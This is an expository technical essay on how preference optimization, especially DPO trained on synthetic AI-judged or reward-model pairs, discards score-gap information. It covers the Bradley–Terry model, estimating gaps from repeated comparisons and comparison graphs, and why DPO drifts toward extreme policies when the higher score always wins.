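# What information is lost when preference optimization is trained on synthetic pairwise comparisons

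## How scores and AI verdicts become training pairs

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", so that it learns to favour responses like the chosen ones. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) on their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

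Lambert (2026) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods are synthetic, meaning that a strong model, instead of a person, rates what other models wrote. The rating is a proxy score, a number that stands in for the real quality of a response. It may come from a reward model or from an AI judge, a language model prompted to rate one response or pick the better of two. A synthetic comparison is a pair of responses whose winner was determined by either source.

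Scores can place one response slightly above a second and far above a third. A pair marked "chosen" and "rejected" keeps only the order. It loses the score gap, which is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The sizes of these gaps make up the scale, which most pipelines have at some point and then discard.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026) describes a current family of Japanese models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) describes the conventional way to build pairs for DPO. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, often five, and score them with a reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

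*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar method in more detail. The fine-tuned model writes four candidates per prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores each along several dimensions. A composite score combines those ratings with the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The top eligible candidate is chosen and the lowest of the other three is rejected. The pair is kept only if the two differ by at least 1.0 on the composite and the chosen answer is the longer one. No person labels anything. The DPO loss receives only the prompt and the two texts in a fixed order, without the other two candidates or any of the scores.

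How to pick the two responses in a pair is a separate design choice. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied use of DPO on AI ratings, had four rated responses per prompt. It used the highest-rated response as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected, to add variety and make the task harder. The same four scores can therefore give a pair with a wide gap or a narrow one, and the two pairs look alike in the training file.

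Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with proxy scores 3, 2 and 0. A beats B by 1 point, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 3.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning gaps into win probabilities, or the reverse, takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a latent score $r(x,y)$, and that

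$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

An equivalent statement uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero for an even chance and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a win equal the score gap. For the three responses this gives:

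| Pair | Score gap | Win probability | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 | win |
| B over C | 2 | 0.88 | win |
| A over C | 3 | 0.95 | win |

A hard label records only which response won, so the score gap between responses can't be recovered from a set of identical wins. A soft label would record the probability of winning, and the log-odds of that probability give the gap. For example, a probability of 0.73 corresponds to a gap of about 1.

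The Bradley–Terry model assumes that only the difference between two scores matters, not their level; that a larger gap always means a more dependable preference; and that gaps add up along a chain, so the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. That seems right, and the derivation that follows makes this approximation part of the training objective.

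### From pairs to a policy

A language model, here called the policy, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model from which training starts, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss in four steps.

They begin with the goal that RLHF already had, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

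$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

This problem has an exact solution:

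$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential in the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. It is optimal because the objective can be written as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest there. However, computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible response.

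The third step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\hat r(y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The term $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, computed by replacing the probabilities of $\pi^*$ with its own. It measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began.

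Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so in the last step it cancels. What remains is a win probability written entirely in terms of the policy. Fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood means minimising, on average over the pairs,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\hat r$ the implicit reward of the policy in training. This is the DPO loss. It is a Bradley–Terry fit in which the policy itself supplies the scores.

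The implicit reward keeps the gaps between scores but not their absolute level. In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and set $\beta=1$. The optimal policy then gives them 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so their implicit rewards are 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. The gaps are still 1 and 2, but each reward is 2.25 below the original score of 3, 2 or 0. The size of this shift depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Even perfect soft labels would therefore not show whether a prompt's three responses were all good or all poor, but that loss is harmless for this objective.

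In the same example, setting $\beta=5$ gives optimal probabilities of 0.422, 0.346 and 0.232, close to their starting values. At $\beta=0.1$, response A has all the probability except about one part in 22,000. Since the formula contains only the ratio $r/\beta$, doubling every score gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, while Tunstall and colleagues used 0.1, as did *Index SLM* three years later. At that setting, a gap of one unit of log-odds changes the odds of writing A rather than B by a factor of 22,000, though that change is spread over all the tokens of two long texts.

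The proxy scores don't appear in the loss, so, as Lambert says, DPO treats every pair with equal weight. More precisely, the gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. At the first step, the policy is the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether it is A over B or A over C. The weights diverge later, but they depend on the policy's progress on each pair, not on how far apart the judge rated the two responses.

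### The scales that pipelines start with

How much information the discarded score gaps contained depends on where the scores came from. The gaps are most informative when the scores come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The fitting minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, the same Bradley–Terry loss but with a separate network supplying the scores, so the gaps are estimated log-odds. If the fit is good, a gap of 1 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that developers should test such a model on held-out comparisons, calibration and downstream behaviour, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute utility.

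Pipelines like this are common. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which an in-house reward model scores sampled responses to writing prompts.

A reward model's scores are not necessarily log-odds, though. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores that two reward models gave to 400 responses on a pair of random prompts. On the first prompt shown for each model, the scores from ArmoRM (the "Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective" reward model) had a mean of 0.166 and a standard deviation of 0.004, while those from a Skywork model had a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of 3.7. If these scores were log-odds, a response one standard deviation above the mean would have a 50.2% chance of beating a response one standard deviation below it under ArmoRM, and a 99.9% chance under Skywork. ArmoRM's raw scores are plainly not log-odds. Its ranking may be just as good, and Xiao and colleagues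 built their main datasets from its scores without converting them, since picking the highest and lowest scorers requires only the order.

Ratings from an AI judge measure quality even more loosely. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate four responses to each of some 64,000 prompts, and *Zephyr* built its pairs from these ratings. Each response got a mark from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For instruction-following, 1 means "Irrelevant", 2 "Partial Focus", 3 "Partial Compliance", 4 "Almost There" and 5 "Comprehensive Compliance". A response that moves from 4 to 5 loses a few minor deviations, while one that moves from 1 to 2 goes from ignoring the request to handling a single aspect of it badly. These steps need not be equal in quality or in log-odds, but averaging the four marks treats them as equal.

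The same dataset has an overall score from 1 to 10, and the prompt defines only 1 (worst) and 10 (best). GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave the aspect marks, but only one response at a time when it gave the overall scores. Cui and colleagues suspect that its standard therefore varied from one response to the next. They trained one reward model with the overall scores and another with the aspect marks. The first agreed with people on 62.0% of one set of human comparisons and the second on 65.2%, but the two were close on the three other sets. They also suggest that marks for separate aspects are more precise, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

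Developers often treat judge ratings as if every one-point step represented the same difference in quality. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) turned ratings on a 1–10 scale into DPO pairs by requiring at least 7 for the chosen response and a margin of at least 2, so a 9 paired with a 7 qualifies just as a 7 paired with a 5 does. The composite score in *CantoneseLLM v2* has even less of a natural unit, because it adds rescaled judge ratings to logarithms of character counts, using weights the developers chose.

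Pairwise verdicts come without a score. When a judge compares several responses two at a time, a developer can rank them by counting wins, but each count depends on the competing responses as much as on the response itself. In the running example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, which spaces the three evenly although the original gap between B and C was twice that between A and B. *FinTrace* (2026), which trains models to use financial tools, does not build a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the trained model's attempt with a reference solution and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The developers keep only the cases where the reference wins, so the training data omits ties and cases where the model's attempt was judged better.

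Pairs can also be made without scoring or comparing any responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs whose chosen response comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and whose rejected response comes from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), about half of Olmo 3's DPO pairs are of this kind, and an AI judge decided the rest. Both kinds are in one training set with the same labels, although the first kind was labeled by which model wrote each response rather than by a judgment of the texts.

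### Lost relative to what?

"Information loss" needs a target, and there are three candidates, which can give opposite answers for the same dataset.

The narrowest is the proxy's own score. If A, B and C had scores of 3, 2 and 0 and the file records only three wins, the gaps are lost, and anyone who kept the scores can check how far a trained policy departs from them. The first DPO experiment was of this type. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier both to pick the winner of each pair and as the true reward in the evaluation. DPO earned more of that reward than the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. So losing the gaps need not ruin the outcome, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing them, because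 the two methods also differ in many other ways. The comparison also covered several values of $\beta$, and choosing $\beta$ freely makes up for any constant factor missing from the scale.

A developer may care instead about the probability that people prefer one response to another. With a well-fitted reward model, this is nearly the same target, because the gaps between scores estimate that probability. The gap between a judge's ratings of 8 and 6 isn't such an estimate, so discarding it may lose little, and may even help if the judge ranks responses well but spaces its ratings very unevenly. The conversion does preserve the judge's own preference, whether or not people share it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* examined Tülu 3, whose developers had GPT-4o rate answers from a pool of 22 models and took the top-rated answer as chosen. After DPO, the model's picks among consumer brands had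 moved about 8 points toward GPT-4o's (90% interval 2 to 14), although the preference data mention almost no brands. The figure is approximate because the comparison used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

The last target is how much better one response actually is, which even perfect knowledge of human preferences would not reveal. Suppose two answers about a medicine differ in one digit of the dose. Most readers will not check, so the votes will split almost evenly and the Bradley–Terry gap will be close to zero, but the difference to a patient could be very large. A clumsy opening sentence might lose 95% of comparisons and hardly matter. A win probability reflects how visible a difference is, how much people agree about it, and how much is at stake. The 3, 2 and 0 of the running example could accurately record the proxy's ratings and fairly estimate what people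 would choose, yet still be a poor guide to what the three responses are worth.

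## Recovering score gaps from repeated and overlapping comparisons

A single hard label gives no information about the size of a score gap, but many hard labels for the same two responses can. Suppose a judge compares A and B a hundred times, and each verdict is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry model. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73 times. We can estimate the gap from this split because B sometimes wins. If A won all hundred comparisons, the gap could be 5 or 50.

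### From win rates to gaps

To get back from wins to a gap, take the log-odds of the observed win rate. With $w$ wins in $n$ verdicts, the estimated gap is

$$\hat\Delta=\log\frac{w}{n-w}.$$

Out of 100 comparisons, 73 wins give an estimated gap of 0.99, 88 wins give 1.99 and 95 wins give 2.94. These estimates are close to the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in the running example.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a source of upsets that produces exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a fixed score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick A over B is the Bradley–Terry probability. (A normal distribution gives a close relative, Thurstone's model of 1927.) The estimated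 gap is then the difference in score divided by the spread of the biases, so a panel whose biases are half as spread out yields gaps twice as large for the same responses. A developer can offset the spread through $\beta$ if the spread is the same for every prompt, but no single $\beta$ can offset it if judges disagree more about poems than about arithmetic.

Asking an AI judge to repeat a comparison adds information only if its answers vary, for instance because the developer samples them at a nonzero temperature. The estimated score gap then reflects the randomness of one model's output, which may differ widely from the disagreement among people.

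Even unlimited verdicts can determine only the gaps between a prompt's scores, not their level. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that comparisons determine all the scores up to one shared constant, provided they link all the items into a connected graph. If a judge compares A with B and C with D but never compares an item from one pair with an item from the other, each pair has its own free constant, and more verdicts on those pairs cannot determine the gap between A and C.

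Ordinary preference data compare only responses to the same prompt, so they determine scores only up to a separate additive constant for each prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would relate these constants to one another. Sun and colleagues argue that reward modelling gains nothing from restricting comparisons to a single prompt. DPO needs that restriction, because the normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

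### How many verdicts a gap needs

An observed win rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true win probability. The log-odds curve has slope $1/(p(1-p))$ at that point. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the estimated gap:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is largest for an even contest and shrinks quickly as one side comes to dominate. For 100 verdicts:

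| True gap | Win probability | Expected upsets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The last figure is too optimistic. With a gap of 6, there is a 78% chance that the weaker response never wins in 100 verdicts, which makes the estimate infinite. If it wins once, the estimate is log 99, or about 4.6, which is the largest finite estimate that 100 verdicts can give. It would take about 8,000 verdicts to measure a gap of 6 as precisely as 100 verdicts measure a gap of 1.

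Infinite estimates are an old problem in sport, where some teams win or lose every game. Ford proved in 1957 that finite estimates exist exactly when, however one splits the items into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. Yan (2014) restates this condition in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, and proposes adding a small number of fictitious wins to both sides of every pair that met. In one of Yan's examples, with four items, adding 0.001 of a win put the best item 7.6 units of log-odds above the worst, while adding two wins put it only 0.7 above. The ranking was the same. Fang and colleagues list penalties on large scores and Bayesian priors as alternatives, but with these too, the analyst's setting determines the size of the gap where the data contain no upsets.

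### What other comparisons add

Comparing two responses with a third can help measure the gap between them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, simplify the calculation with an electrical analogy. Each compared pair is a resistor with resistance $1/(n\,p(1-p))$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the probability that one response beats the other. This resistance is the squared standard error of the direct estimate. With enough data, the squared standard error of a gap estimated from all the comparisons is the effective resistance between the two responses. Resistances add along a chain, and a second route between the same two responses lowers the effective resistance.

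In the running example, suppose the judge gives 100 verdicts on each of the three pairs. The direct verdicts on A and C estimate their gap of 3 with a standard error of 0.47. Adding the estimated A–B and B–C gaps gives a smaller standard error, 0.38, because the responses in those pairs are closer in score and the lower-scored one wins more often. Using all 300 verdicts reduces the standard error to 0.30.

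The gain is larger for a gap of 6. Suppose the developer has other responses whose scores lie at even intervals between the two, and spreads the same 100 verdicts over the steps:

| Design | Standard error for the gap of 6 | Chance that some step has no upset |
|---|---|---|
| One direct comparison | 2.0 | 78% |
| Two steps of 3 | 0.94 | 17% |
| Three steps of 2 | 0.93 | 4% |
| Six steps of 1 | 1.35 | 3% |

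Six steps cut the error by a third. Three steps cut it further, because each of the six gets only about 17 verdicts and their errors accumulate. These figures assume that gaps add up. If the log-odds for the end points differ from the sum of the log-odds for the steps, more verdicts on the steps make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

With a fixed set of responses, the estimated gaps converge to the true ones as long as the graph is connected and the number of verdicts on every compared pair keeps growing. Larger collections are harder because the number of unknown scores grows too. Much of the earlier theory also assumed that every pair was equally likely to be compared, an assumption Han and colleagues drop. For $n$ items whose scores span a bounded range, they give an error bound that holds for all estimated gaps simultaneously and is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional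 to the square root of the effective resistance between the two items, times $\sqrt{\log n}$. The second is proportional to $(\log n)^2$ divided by the spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the whole graph is. The graph may be very uneven, provided that its spectral gap grows faster than $(\log n)^2$.

In a well-connected graph with at most one comparison per pair, the effective resistance between two items is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of comparisons involving each item, so it matters little whether the two were ever compared directly. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 1,076 tennis players and 124,005 matches. They fitted scores to the real results, treated those scores as the truth and simulated new results from them. For nine pairs of players, including four who had never met, nominal 95% intervals for the score gap contained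 the true value between 93.6% and 96.4% of the time. The simulated matches follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction, so this tests the estimation, but not whether real tennis results fit the model.

In their other simulations, estimating gaps accurately took a lot of data. True scores lay between −1.5 and 1.5, so no true gap could exceed 3. With 2,048 items and about 34 comparisons per item, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08. With 16,384 items and about 96 comparisons per item, it still averaged 2.31. Typical errors were far smaller. With 8,192 items, pairs within one group of 20 had a mean error of 0.34. When each member of that group was compared with 80% of all the items, the mean error fell to 0.039, but the 95% intervals for these pairs missed the true gap much too often. The random error had become so small that a systematic error, which depends on the rest of the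 graph, was no longer negligible relative to it.

### One verdict per pair

Preference datasets are much sparser than the tennis network. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scored 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,000 comparisons for 320,000 responses by Fang and colleagues' count. Ignoring constants, $N\log N$ would be about 4 million, and even that many would not be enough without comparisons that link responses to different prompts.

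Training is possible because a reward model computes every score from the text with one shared function, rather than estimating each score separately. DPO does the same with the policy's weights. A single win would imply an infinite gap if the model fitted it alone. The model gets a finite gap by fitting many pairs that it represents in similar ways. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in that one answer includes a worked example, and that answer wins 731 times. A model that represents all these differences alike will fit a gap of about 1 to each pair, with a standard error of 0.07.

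The upsets used to estimate the gap for one prompt therefore come from other prompts, so the estimate is accurate only if the grouped pairs have similar gaps. If the worked example makes no difference in half of the pairs and is worth a gap of 3 in the other half, the expected number of wins is 726, which is too close to 731 to distinguish. The fitted gap is again about 1, although no pair has a gap of 1. The model could recover the true gaps only if it had features that separate the two halves, such as whether the question involves arithmetic.

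Sun and colleagues prove that the win probabilities predicted by a neural network fitted this way converge to the true ones as the number of pairs $n$ grows. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response) and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the embedding and $s$ reflects how smooth and regular the true preferences are. For embeddings with thousands of dimensions, that exponent is usually close to zero, so the theorem is little help in deciding how many pairs to collect.

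### Margin and connectivity

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what makes one set of pairs more informative than another for a model of this kind. They measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned scores rank correctly. The scores rank a pair correctly whenever the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the true gap. Accuracy therefore depends on the sizes of the true gaps, which they call the margin, and of the errors.

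The errors depend in turn on what they call connectivity:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two score functions the model could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair. The numerator measures how far the two functions disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator measures how far they disagree on the test responses. A value near zero means two functions can agree on almost every training pair and still rank the test responses very differently, so we cannot tell from the training data which is right.

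When every response to a single prompt has its own free score, $\lambda$ is the number of responses times the spectral gap of the comparison graph. For a chain of seven responses, like the one formed by the six steps above, $\lambda$ is 0.23. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 21 possible pairs raises it to 2.33.

Pukdee and colleagues prove two bounds. The first caps the average squared error of the estimated gaps at a quantity that grows with the flexibility of the model, shrinks with more data, and is inversely proportional to $\lambda$. The second is a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs ranked correctly is at least the share whose true gap is $k$ or more, minus a penalty proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda)$. Wide gaps raise the share above the threshold, but allowing them also loosens both bounds, because the constants contain $1/(p(1-p))$, where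 $p$ is the win probability in the most lopsided comparison the model allows. This factor is about 80 times larger when gaps can reach 6 than when they stop at 1.

Their first experiment isolates the effect of the score margin. The ground truth was a small neural network that scored 16 items against one another, with scores between −1 and 1, and the labels were sampled from a Bradley–Terry model of those scores. A second version kept the order of the scores but spaced them evenly, at least 0.125 apart. The learner ranked the items considerably better in this version, especially when it had few comparisons and on pairs whose original scores were closest. The difference narrowed with more data. Even spacing destroys the original scale, but here it made the order easier to learn, which is an improvement for a developer who needs only a ranking.

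The second experiment held the true scores fixed and varied which responses served as the rejected ones, from mostly low scorers to mostly high scorers. Connectivity peaked at 3.97 near uniform sampling and fell to 0.033 at the low-scoring extreme and 0.006 at the high-scoring one. Accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was low, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues call the extremes "easy" and "hard" negatives, but these labels can be misleading because the chosen responses had to shift along with the rejected ones to keep the target scores unchanged. As a result, nearly all comparisons at each extreme were between responses of similar quality. The experiment therefore shows how accuracy suffers when comparisons stay within a narrow band of quality, but it does not test pairing the best response with the worst.

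In a further experiment, choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the true gaps were wide, but no arrangement of the comparisons made up for narrow gaps.

They also computed both quantities for four real datasets. For each one, they trained a simple linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using text embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a Skywork reward model:

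| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity to the test pairs (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a set of human preferences between forum answers, has the narrowest gaps but still beats the two safety-focused sets. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its better coverage of the distinctions in the test data. UltraFeedback has less connectivity than SHP but wider gaps, and it has the highest accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations with much confidence, and UltraFeedback also has the advantage that the test prompts resemble its own. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF although it is lower on both measures. The test labels come from a reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with a proxy. They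 also measure only whether responses are ranked in the right order, not whether the fitted gaps are the right size.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) apply the same two measures to the usual pipeline, which samples $N$ responses per prompt. A larger $N$ widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but it concentrates the chosen ones near the top and leaves few comparisons among middling responses. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap, as AI verdicts usually are. Developers use two versions of this pipeline, in which the rejected response is either a random remaining candidate or the worst one. In their analysis of both versions, the higher-scoring response always wins, so the data contain no upsets from which to measure a gap.

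## What remains when the higher score always wins

In the most common synthetic pipelines, a reward model gives each response a fixed score and the higher score always wins, so the label is just the sign of the score gap. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, built part of their training data this way, keeping the best and worst of five responses as scored by the reward model PairRM. Running PairRM again on the same five responses would produce the same pair every time.

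### Different scores, identical labels

No algorithm can recover the scale of the scores from labels that record only which response scored higher. Let $r$ be the proxy score and $g$ any strictly increasing function, which may differ from one prompt to the next. Then $g(r(y_1))>g(r(y_2))$ exactly when $r(y_1)>r(y_2)$. Scoring with $g(r)$ instead of $r$ therefore gives every pair the same label and selects the same best and worst response from any set of candidates, so both sets of scores produce the same training file. A training algorithm's only inputs are that file, the reference policy and its own settings, so it must return the same policy for both. More data doesn't help, because each additional label is also the same under both.

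Here are three sets of scores for the running example, with the policy that would be optimal for each at $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy:

| Scores of A, B, C | Labels | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | A over B, B over C, A over C | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | the same | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 |
| 3, 0.1, 0 | the same | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 |

With the second set, B is nearly as good as A, and the best policy produces the two about equally often. With the third, B is nearly as bad as C.

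Adjusting $\beta$ can make up for a missing common factor, but an increasing function can also change the ratio between gaps. The gap between B and C is 2 times the gap between A and B in the first row, 29 times in the second, and 1/29 in the third, so no choice of $\beta$ turns one row into another.

The proof assumes that the choice of pairs also depends only on the order. A margin filter breaks this assumption. *CantoneseLLM v2* drops pairs whose composite scores differ by less than 1.0, so anyone who knows the rule knows that each remaining pair has a gap of at least 1.0. Applying the same rule to all three pairs above would remove A over B from the second row and B over C from the third, so the three files would differ. The filtered files would therefore retain coarse information about the score scale, but the DPO loss does not explicitly use it because it has no term for a missing pair.

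### DPO on labels without upsets

For a pair in which the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the other's by $d$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. It equals 0.69 when $d=0$, 0.31 when $d=1$, 0.0067 when $d=5$ and 0.000045 when $d=10$, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero. If the lower-scoring response sometimes wins, each of those pairs adds a loss that grows with the gap, and the total loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the win rate. Without such pairs, a larger gap always lowers the loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the best prediction for a pair is the log-odds of its true win probability, which is infinite when that probability is 1.

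Every actual training run stops at some finite gap, and in a simple case we can calculate which. Suppose that there is one pair, that each response has its own adjustable logit, and that training uses plain gradient descent with small steps. The chosen response's logit rises at the rate $\beta\sigma(-d)$ and the rejected one's falls at the same rate, so $d$ grows at the rate $2\beta^2/(1+e^{d})$. Starting from $d=0$, this gives

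$$e^{d}+d=1+2\beta^2t,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The proxy's score gap appears nowhere in the equation. The learned gap reaches 1 when $2\beta^2t$ is 2.7, reaches 3 when it is 22, and reaches 10 when it is about 22,000. Growth this slow can look like convergence on a training curve, although the gap has no limit to converge to. The optimizers in common use rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradient, which changes the formula, but they have no access to the score gap either.

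When the data contains all three pairs from the running example, the same calculation gives equal and opposite changes in the logits of A and C, and no change in B's. The learned gap between A and B therefore equals the gap between B and C at every step, for all three rows of the table.

A neural network doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so the learned gap for one pair also depends on similar pairs. The gap ends up wide if the winning responses in many of those pairs have the same features as the winner in this one, and narrow if they have the opposite features. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that when a policy cannot represent every set of gaps, DPO finds the closest fit it can, weighting the error on each pair by the number of times the pair was compared. A developer who samples one kind of comparison more often will therefore change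 the learned gaps even if the scores stay the same.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out where training would end if it never stopped. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a free parameter for each response. They argue that this simplification is close to practice, since policies have billions of parameters and most pairs have a single label. Under these assumptions, each rejected response has zero probability at every global minimum, for any $\beta$. In their account, $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this point but not where the point is. The chosen responses need only keep some probability above zero, so a policy can be at a global minimum even if it almost never writes them and puts nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset.

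### Why the KL penalty stops working

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty that is supposed to prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why it fails. If A always beats C, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that only with an infinite gap between their rewards. The optimal ratio of C's probability to A's contains the factor $e^{-(r(A)-r(C))/\beta}$, which is then zero for any finite $\beta$. With a uniform reference policy over three responses, putting all the probability on A gives a KL divergence of only $\log 3$, about 1.1, so no finite $\beta$ makes the penalty large enough to offset an infinite reward gap.

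They tested this on three responses with the labels A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried. Human data can cause the same problem. If a response has a true win probability of 0.8 and three people compare it with another, all three will prefer it about half the time, which makes the estimated probability 1. With one label per pair, the estimate is always 0 or 1 unless the model pools evidence across similar pairs.

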